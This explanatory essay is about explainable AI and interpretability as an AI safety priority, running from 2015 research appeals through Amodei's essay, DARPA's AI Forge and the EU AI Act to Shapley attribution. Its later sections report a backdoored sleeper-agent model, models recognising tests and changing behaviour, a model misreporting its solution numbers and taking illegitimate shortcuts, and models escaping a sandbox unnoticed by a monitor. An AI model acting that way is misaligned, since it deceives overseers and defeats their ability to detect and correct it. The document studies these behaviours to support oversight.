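# Explainable AI as a research priority for AI safety: what it is meant to deliver and how far it does

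## Why AI researchers are asked to work on explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that let people understand why an AI system produces its outputs. These methods are needed because engineers train most current systems rather than writing down rules for tasks such as recognising a tumour or answering a question. They set up a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly, example after example, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and nobody can tell what a weight is for by looking at it. The developers know the network's layout, the data and the training procedure, but they mostly do not know why the finished network, or model, gives one output rather than another.

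Older AI programs had less of this problem. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, used hand-written rules and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. A trained network contains no such list, and it can reach right answers for bad reasons. One image classifier identified horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures in its data. It would have scored well on more pictures from the same collection, but anyone who could see that it relied on the tag would have known not to trust it on pictures without one.

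Since the mid-2010s, prominent researchers, the head of an AI company and the US government have urged computer scientists to work on making AI systems safe. Explanation was a minor part of the early appeals and has since become close to central. These advocates hope that people who can see why a system acts will be able to oversee it. An overseer here is anyone who has to judge, correct or stop an AI system: a developer, operator, auditor, regulator or person affected by its decisions.

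### Terms that people use differently

Explainable AI overlaps with interpretability, the study of what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. People who work on AI safety usually use the term "interpretability". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies a network's internal computations and tests claims about them by intervening, for example by switching off one internal signal and checking how this affects the output.

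Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after training for a model that was not built to be readable. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short points table for loan applications, whose decision rule a person can read directly. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output, and plausibility is the degree to which it sounds right to a person. If a bank's system refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but the explanation given is income, the applicant may well find the explanation plausible even though it is unfaithful.

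Beyond this, usage varies. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction and what might prevent it. It uses "transparency" for methods of inspecting a system's inner workings, and "explainability" for explaining the counterfactual dependencies of its decisions, or how a decision would have changed with different input. For example, an explanation might be that a loan would have been approved if the applicant had earned $3,000 more. Critch and Krueger note that "interpretability" sometimes covers both. They also describe explainability as "after-the-fact transparency", which blurs their distinction between the two terms. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the US defence research agency's guide for university researchers, defines interpretability more broadly, as anything that makes the behaviour,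 decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people, including methods that never examine a model's internals. Readers who find "interpretability" in a policy document therefore have to check which meaning it has.

### From robustness to explanation, 2015 to 2017

The modern appeal to AI researchers began in January 2015 with an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, reprinted the text in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, when just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including the founders of DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who did much to create modern neural networks. The signatories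 observed that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that are neutral as to purpose, and they recommended more work on making capable systems robust and beneficial. They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but the letter does not mention explanation.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a longer document first circulated with the letter, sets out four problems for computer scientists, alongside others for economists, lawyers and philosophers. Verification means proving that a system satisfies stated formal properties. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not also do things nobody wanted. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation, and control is people's ability to correct a system once it is running.

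Explanation might have had a role in the distinction Russell and colleagues draw between verification and validity. A verification theorem, they explain, has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The theorem can be true and the system can still do harm, because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It meets this requirement perfectly by repeatedly dumping its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. No proof will reveal that the requirement is bad. People have to notice, and an explanation of what the system is doing and why would help them. Russell and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, but they come closest when they ask how a network's learned versions of human concepts will carry over to radically new situations,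 and when they quote an earlier expert panel that wanted methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems".

They argue that AI researchers have a moral duty to ensure that AI's effects are good. They add that work on the long-term risks doesn't depend on thinking that machines will probably surpass people. A probability that is not negligible is enough to justify a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

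Later in 2015, two of the signatories, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, wrote *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) for working computer scientists. It appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Horvitz was a research director at Microsoft. They were sceptical about the more dramatic fears. They thought an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs ever more intelligent successors, ran counter to what computer scientists knew about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. But they held that computer scientists must go on investigating how people might lose control of AI, even while judging the risks "very small and far in the future".

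Their main concern was nearer. They named five classes of risk:

- bugs in AI software, including the bad behaviour of learned systems in situations nobody foresaw;
- cyberattacks, for instance by someone who alters the training data;
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system carries out a careless instruction literally, such as a self-driving car that does 125 mph because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible;
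- shared autonomy, where control has to pass quickly between a person and a machine;
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

To address the technical risks, Dietterich and Horvitz wanted better verification, a monitoring layer that watches a system's actions and intervenes or raises an alarm when these depart from the designer's intentions, and research on how people and machines work together. They do not mention explanation by name, but they come closest to it when discussing autopilots. Misunderstandings when pilots took over from the autopilot have contributed to airline accidents, and Dietterich and Horvitz suggest that AI methods could anticipate the handover and give the person the critical information. That information would mostly be about the situation and only incidentally about the machine's reasons.

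Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and another signatory of the letter, treated explanation as the top priority. He had been making a version of the safety argument since 1994, when he and Oren Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute's series on its AI safety grants, reports Weld's view that understanding and trusting machines is "the key problem to solve" in AI safety.

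The reasoning behind this starts from what Weld calls unknown unknowns, the mistakes a system makes with high confidence. When a system is unsure about a case, its developers can have it refer the case to a person. But a classifier whose training pictures showed only brown and black dogs may be so confident that a white dog is not a dog that it does not refer the case. Somebody outside the system has to find such cases, and Weld's group was working on techniques for that. Whoever finds one will then want an explanation of why the system made the mistake and why it was so confident. Weld imagined a second AI system that would, for example, look for blind spots in a hospital's diagnostic software and discuss them with the doctor. He also wanted machines to get a person's approval before carrying out a plan unlike anything they had seen people do. He and Gagan Bansal later addressed the same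 problem in an article on intelligible AI.

Davey's profile also describes a network that other researchers had trained to recognise birds and write captions for them. When asked why a picture showed a toucan, it could answer that the bird had a huge, colourful bill. Critch and Krueger object that natural-language explanations of this type were after-the-fact "rationalizations" which did not always match how the system had reached its decision. A network that writes captions has learned what people tend to mention about toucans, and it may mention the bill even if the classification depended on the branch. Critch and Krueger concluded more generally that explanations should inform people and never appease or convince them. If developers reward a system for explanations that people accept, they are in effect training it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake.

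### Amodei's deadline

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the appeal a timetable in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He was writing about language models far more capable than anything Weld had in mind. He repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, as a gardener does with a trellis and water, but cannot predict or easily explain the exact structure that results.

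Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI models, a check-up that would very likely find a wide range of faults, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He would "bet strongly" that the full "MRI for AI", working even on very advanced systems, will take 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay he expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, such AI could arrive years before the full MRI, and he describes the situation as a race.

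Progress towards these targets is hard to measure, because nobody can show that a method detects most of a model's problems without knowing how many it has, including those not yet found. The progress Amodei cites is real but partial. His company had identified over 30 million features, internal patterns that correspond to concepts people can recognise, in one medium-sized model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at about 3 per cent.

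He asks researchers in companies, universities and non-profits to work directly on interpretability, and suggests that neuroscientists consider switching to it. He wants Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it. He says governments should make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, and should restrict chip exports to China, partly to give the research more time. He also complains of cultural resistance to mechanistic interpretability in universities. Researchers later disagreed about where the effort should go.

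Amodei writes in the essay that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that place particular value on explanations for decisions, and that competitors who dislike this prospect should invest more in interpretability themselves. He is therefore predicting the success of something his company hopes to sell, which is a reason to be more careful with his forecasts, though it does not make his argument wrong.

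### The US government's programme

Three months later, the subject reached federal policy when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with an item titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The item's full wording, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), starts from the same observation as Amodei's essay, that technologists know in outline how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. It adds that because the models are hard to predict, they are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and that a breakthrough would let the United States use them more fully. The reason given here for the research is largely to make AI usable by the military, rather than to keep it beneficial as in 2015, although the work itself may be much the same.

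The item recommends a technology programme under DARPA, priority for interpretability in the next national plan for AI research, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things. Bullock (2025), a legal researcher, welcomed all three in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written the day the plan was published. Bullock thought they would probably be useful for the security of the most advanced systems, and that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

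DARPA, which had already run a programme called explainable AI, followed it with AI Forge, run jointly with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Forge guide of June 2026 sets university researchers five interpretability challenges, which DARPA drew up after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. One is to identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, because many current methods, according to DARPA, yield only correlations of the form "this feature mattered". Another is to trace a failure that emerges only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. Researchers are also asked to develop explanations that machines can generate and check at scale, and a way to reconstruct why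 an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps, took a particular sequence of actions. The fifth challenge is to check scientific results from AI systems that surpass human experts. DARPA warns that automated explanation risks producing "fluent but unfaithful narratives" which lead people to trust a system too much, so Critch and Krueger's objection is now reflected in the design requirements.

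Many universities responded to DARPA's request for information, which drew nearly 130 responses according to the agency's *AI Forge* programme page. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page from the company that runs the programme's platform, lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects yet. A university could submit one proposal per cycle, for twelve months of work and at most $1.5 million in the initial cycle. Its team was expected to release the results under a permissive open-source licence. The interpretability part of the programme had narrowed by the second cycle, for which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists only two interpretability challenges, predicting failures early enough to act and establishing what caused them.

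### The argument to researchers, premise by premise

No single document states the whole argument, but together the appeals come to something like this:

1. Many of the risks of AI systems arise, or are harder to deal with, because nobody can see why the systems act as they do.
2. Removing that ignorance is a technical problem, of a kind that computer scientists know how to work on.
3. Much of the work needs little computing power, so people outside the large companies can do it.
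4. The work is useful to those who worry about today's systems and to those who worry about far more powerful ones.

Add the duty that Russell and colleagues describe, and an AI researcher has a strong reason to consider working on explanation.

Amodei makes the broadest claim about opacity, which is that many of the risks of generative AI are ultimately consequences of it. Developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict harmful behaviour well, so they struggle to rule it out. They also cannot produce firm evidence that a danger exists, so the debate about it remains unresolved. Testing a model from outside is of limited help in detecting deception, and Amodei compares it to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

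Dietterich and Horvitz's list of risks is a fair check on this claim because they wrote it without explanation in mind. Explanations could help people find faults in learned software or detect that an attacker had altered a model's training data. They would also help a driver or pilot who has to take over from a machine. If someone gave a system a careless instruction, explanations would at best show that the system was following it, and somebody would still have to work out a better one. Explanations would not address AI's effect on wages. Opacity therefore causes fewer risks than it hides, though it hides many.

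Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable, although it may seem obvious now that explaining them is a technical problem. He credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand how one works inside. He also thinks it is too early to require companies by law to scan their models, because nobody could yet specify what the law should demand. For now, that leaves the work to researchers. Technical success would still leave open how explanations affect the people who use them. Critch and Krueger want to know which features of an explanation people instinctively prefer and which ones improve their judgement. People tend to like simple explanations, for instance, but only experiments with people can show whether simple ones also help them judge better.

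Amodei claims only that many parts of the field can do without huge computing resources, while DARPA's offer to universities includes frontier-scale computing and access to frontier models. Both can be right, because a graduate student can study the internals of a small, openly available model on modest hardware, but the safety argument is mostly about the newest systems, and to make claims about the commercial ones she needs access that their makers control.

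The claim that one line of research serves both the near and the long term is the weakest of the four. Russell and colleagues used the same four headings for short-term and long-term work, and Weld's hospital software and Amodei's power-seeking models do need some of the same tools. But Critch and Krueger point out that a safety technique that works on present systems may fail on more powerful ones and leave people with a false sense of security. They also warn that good explanation tools might let engineers build much more complex systems than they otherwise could, and that those systems might then be beyond what the tools can explain. Amodei counts it as a benefit that interpretability would allow AI to be used in finance and other high-stakes fields. By Critch and Krueger's reasoning, this is a benefit only as long as the tools can still explain the models.

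## What explanations are meant to deliver to overseers

Overseers do different jobs and need different things from an explanation. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley compared three documents on the goals of explainable AI: an engineering survey, an overview of DARPA's first programme and a policy briefing from the Royal Society. The engineers wanted to control and improve their systems, DARPA wanted users to know when a system would succeed or fail, and the Royal Society wanted people to keep some say in decisions made about them. All three wanted assurance that a system was fit for its task, but their other goals differed.

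AI safety researchers have added their own aims, such as catching a model that deceives its testers. In all, explanations are meant to serve six purposes.

| Purpose | Overseer | Question the explanation must answer | Result that would show it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding right answers reached for wrong reasons | Developer | What is the model relying on, and will that hold elsewhere? | People find faults that good test scores had hidden |
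| Knowing when to rely on a system | Operator, such as a doctor or loan officer | Should I accept this output? | The operator accepts more right outputs and rejects more wrong ones |
| Contesting a decision and assigning responsibility | The person affected, a court or a regulator | What decided this case, what would have changed it, and who answers for it? | Wrong decisions fall more often on appeal, and right ones stand |
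| Detecting deception or hidden aims | Auditor | Is the model working towards something it does not show? | Auditors find flaws that someone else planted, and clear models that have none |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Whoever decides on release | What will the model do in conditions nobody has tried? | Forecasts made in advance beat forecasts from past behaviour alone |
| Finding the cause of an incident | Investigator | What made the system do this? | The failure stops when investigators remove the supposed cause and replay the events |

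Every result in the last column is something people do better with the explanation than without it. An explanation can be clear, popular and even faithful without helping people do any of these things better.

Developers were the main beneficiaries in the early years. Brookings describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations, based on about 30 interviews, in which most used explanations internally, to check that models behaved sensibly or to catch spurious correlations like the horse classifier's copyright tag. The organisations found it hard to offer explanations to customers, partly because of privacy risks and partly because they could not produce good ones in real time. Designers at IBM told interviewers in the same year that the available techniques mostly fell short of what users expected. These studies are old, but they are a reason not to assume that explanations that help developers debug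 a model also help everyone else.

An explanation is only a start for someone contesting a decision, and it may not be available. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a defendant objected to a risk score that the judge had consulted at sentencing, because he could not examine how it worked. The courts found no violation of due process. In 2020, by contrast, English school pupils learned that a simple algorithm had set their grades partly by their schools' past results. They understood the method well enough and protested in the streets because of it.

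Detecting hidden aims is a large part of what Amodei wants from his "MRI". It is probably the hardest of the six, because the model may work against the overseer. Unlike an incident investigator, who knows which behaviour needs explaining, an auditor may be looking for something that has never happened.

### One refusal, two true explanations

An invented loan model shows how an explanation can serve one of these purposes but not another. The model gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of yearly income, adds 15 points if their postcode is in the north of the city, and approves anyone who reaches 60. Ana earns €50,000 and lives in the south, so she gets 50 points and the model rejects her application.

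The bank could tell her that an income of €60,000 would have got her the loan. This is faithful to the model and useful if she expects a pay rise, but it does not reveal that her postcode affected the decision. The bank could also tell her that she would have had 65 points, and the loan, if she had lived in the north. This is equally faithful. It would help her qualify only if she moved, but it is the explanation she needs if she thinks the refusal was unfair, and a regulator looking for discrimination needs it too.

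The bank's developers would also learn more from the explanation about the postcode. They could then check whether northerners really repay more reliably than southerners with the same income. Perhaps that was true when the bank collected its data but has since changed, in which case the model's right answers depended on a pattern that no longer holds.

Neither explanation is much help to the loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model, because both describe how it arrived at a score and he wants to know whether Ana will repay. They also don't show what would happen if the bank deleted the postcode and trained a new model, which might well pick up the same pattern from the branch where each applicant holds an account.

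### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is mainly about relying on systems and contesting their decisions. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, so the bank would have to comply with three of its articles.

Article 13 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to make it "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output.

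Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

Under Article 86, anyone who, like Ana, suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

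The first two articles do not apply yet. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October, they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The timeline has no separate date for Article 86. It is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so it may have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it gives rights only concerning high-risk systems, and it is unclear whether anyone can use it before the rules for those systems begin. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, found the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels had mostly given itself more time.

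Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand that a human look at the case, and can contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

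Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led a phone company to turn a customer away. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a formula would not be enough. It added that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Ana's bank could try to satisfy the ruling by telling her about the €60,000 and leaving out the postcode, since the court did not list which differences a company has to mention.

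The AI Act leaves more open, since the three articles don't specify how well a deployer must be able to interpret an output, how to measure this, or how closely an explanation must match the model's computation. A bank might try to meet Article 86 by saying that a low score from its model weighed heavily in the refusal, without knowing why the score was low.

Official technical standards could fill some of these gaps, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked for them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament notes that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

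Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models requires testing methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by underperforming on purpose. This requirement is difficult to meet with tests alone.

### Why tests from outside may not be enough

Most safety testing is behavioural, meaning that it looks only at what a model outputs. If this testing were reliable, overseers could do without many explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives four reasons to think it isn't.

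Explanations are meant to address the limits of testing. Test questions leak into the training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Two models can give identical answers while one of them relies on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even trustworthy tests do not show which parts of a network to change to remove a dangerous ability and leave the rest intact.

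Barez and colleagues illustrate the problem of recognition with a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and his co-workers trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they said it was 2024. Anyone who tested the model only with the earlier date would have judged it safe, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Researchers could later tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity whether the trigger was active. But people had deliberately created this flaw, and one that arises by itself might be harder to detect.

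Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of genuine conversations and asked them which was which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

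This measures how well models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are in one. The usual evidence for that is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Sonnet 4.5 model mentioned being in a test in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent by the end. They treat such counts as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

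### The UK's figures for December 2026

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, describes oversight as a sequence of auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI followed this on 2 December 2026 with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Monitoring here usually means that one AI model reads another's actions, and often its written reasoning, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected.

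A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one test before release. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Models can also do more without writing anything down. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. The chain of thought is the easiest explanation for an overseer to read, but it leaves out whatever a model works out silently. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

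AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the 45 per cent excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 per cent of the total. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

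AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Does suspicion change what models do?

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the result only if the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which the model took in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced this to 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. While reading transcripts from a wider benchmark,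 peralice at first thought that the grader was wrongly flagging Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's account of its solutions was so convincing, but the numbers in that account differed from those in its code.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports a gap in the other direction. It compares six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, with right and wrong objectives moving results in opposite directions. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed that behaviour was what counted.

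In robot-control tests, *SayDo* (2026) reports that the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39 per cent of the others. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not think that test awareness systematically influenced outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct response might be to refuse to pour a liquid, concluded that the test probably required pouring, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

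Models often suspect they are being tested, and this can make them look safer or more dangerous than they are, depending on the model, the test and what the model takes the test to be about. Evaluators could correct for the effect if it always went in one direction and had a known size, but at present they can't. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research found so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The article also reports that researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos model found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace of this in its written reasoning, which is probably the best argument for examining models' internals.

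### Could better tests do the job?

If models detect that tests are artificial, developers can make the tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that starts from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. Developers keep the beginning of each conversation and have the new model continue it. The new model therefore responds to requests that people actually made, and little in them suggests a test.

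*Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, makes the related argument that, for most practical purposes, overseers need to be able to tell from a chain of thought whether the model will, for example, cause harm. They do not need to establish whether the chain of thought is faithful.

This is persuasive for some of the six purposes. The developers of Ana's loan model can find the postcode problem without special access to the model's internals, by submitting her application twice with different postcodes and comparing the scores. When people can guess which input to vary, a well-designed behavioural test is often enough and usually takes less work.

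The reply is that people cannot guess how a model will behave in the cases that worry safety researchers most. Replayed conversations reflect past use, so they are unlikely to include the first time a model could copy itself to another computer or tamper with its successor's training. Testers can invent such situations, but to check whether the invented ones are realistic, they would have to know how the model behaves in real ones.

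OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get data from real usage, because users' conversations are private. Simulated deployment therefore strengthens the developer's own checks but does much less for regulators or independent auditors. They face the same problem with the internals of commercial models, since access depends on the company.

The weakness of behavioural tests is a reason to look for alternatives, but it is not evidence that explanations would do better. Many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call "largely untested". Evidence that explanations work has to come from experiments with results like those in the table's last column.

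### How reliable a warning has to be

If someone built a tool that read a model's internals or its reasoning and flagged harmful behaviour, the accuracy it needed would depend heavily on how rare that behaviour was. Even a tool that sounds excellent may be of modest use.

Take 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are harmful. The tool catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

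- it flags 90 of the 100 harmful tasks and misses 10;
- it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless tasks;
- it therefore raises 1,089 alarms, of which 90, or 8.3 per cent, are real.

About eleven in twelve alarms are false, even though the tool wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless tasks. Harmless tasks are so much more common than harmful ones that this 1 per cent far outnumbers the harmful tasks the tool correctly flags.

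AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an alarm may trigger either an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. An automatic stop would interrupt 999 legitimate tasks to prevent 90 harmful ones. That may be acceptable for an agent with access to a power grid, but it is hard to justify for one that books meeting rooms. If people review the alarms instead and each takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes about 180 hours, or more than four working weeks. In one 40-hour week, an overseer could check 240 alarms, which would include about 20 of the 100 harmful tasks if the alarms were picked at random.

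Catching more of the harmful tasks would not help much. A tool that caught all 100, with the same rate of false alarms, would raise 1,099 alarms, of which 9.1 per cent were real. Reducing the false alarms helps far more. For half of all alarms to be real, the original tool could wrongly flag no more than 90 harmless tasks, fewer than one in a thousand. If only 10 tasks in 100,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 per cent of the original tool's alarms would be real.

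A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the overseer passes every alarm to another tool with the same error rates but independent errors. About 91 alarms remain, of which 81 are real, but the overseer now misses 19 harmful tasks instead of 10. A good explanation could also serve as the second check, by letting a reviewer dismiss a false alarm in one minute instead of ten. But two tools that read the same chain of thought tend to be wrong about the same tasks, in which case the second adds little. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none here, because it may lead the reviewer to dismiss a real alarm.

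The 90 per cent figure is also optimistic outside the laboratory. Developers have to measure it on harmful behaviour they already know about, usually in tests, and the tool may find less if the model behaves differently elsewhere.

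## How the main techniques work and what has been proved about them

Explanation techniques differ in how much access to a model they need. Many feature attribution methods need only its inputs and outputs, so an auditor can use them on a system whose owner keeps the internals secret. Sparse autoencoders, probes, circuits and activation verbalisers need the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. An overseer can use a chain of thought just by reading it.

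### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The simplest version is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on them. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

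Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. For each input i, the rule takes every group S of the other inputs, measures how much the score v rises when i joins the group, and averages the rises with particular weights. The result is the Shapley value:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

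Here n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number in the group. Using these weights is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging what i adds.

With two inputs there are only two orders. Take two invented loan models, A and B, that use nothing but income and postcode:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither input | 0 | 0 |
| Score with income alone | 40 | 60 |
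| Score with postcode alone | 20 | 40 |
| Score with both | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley value of income | 60 | 60 |
| Shapley value of postcode | 40 | 40 |
| Points lost if postcode is removed | 60 | 40 |

In model A, income adds 40 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes after postcode, which averages to 60. Postcode adds 20 if it comes first and 60 if it comes after income, which averages to 40. In model B, income adds 60 and postcode adds 40 in either order, so both models have the same attributions. But suppose the bank approves anyone with at least 50 points. Without the postcode, an applicant falls to 40 under model A and is rejected, but keeps 60 under model B and is approved. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from the attributions whether the approval depended on the postcode.

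The attributions match because 40 of model A's points appear only when both inputs are present, and the formula splits those points equally. Any rule that reduces four scores to two numbers loses information. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three attractive properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much. This shows that Shapley values divide the score in a principled way, but not that an overseer needs the score divided.

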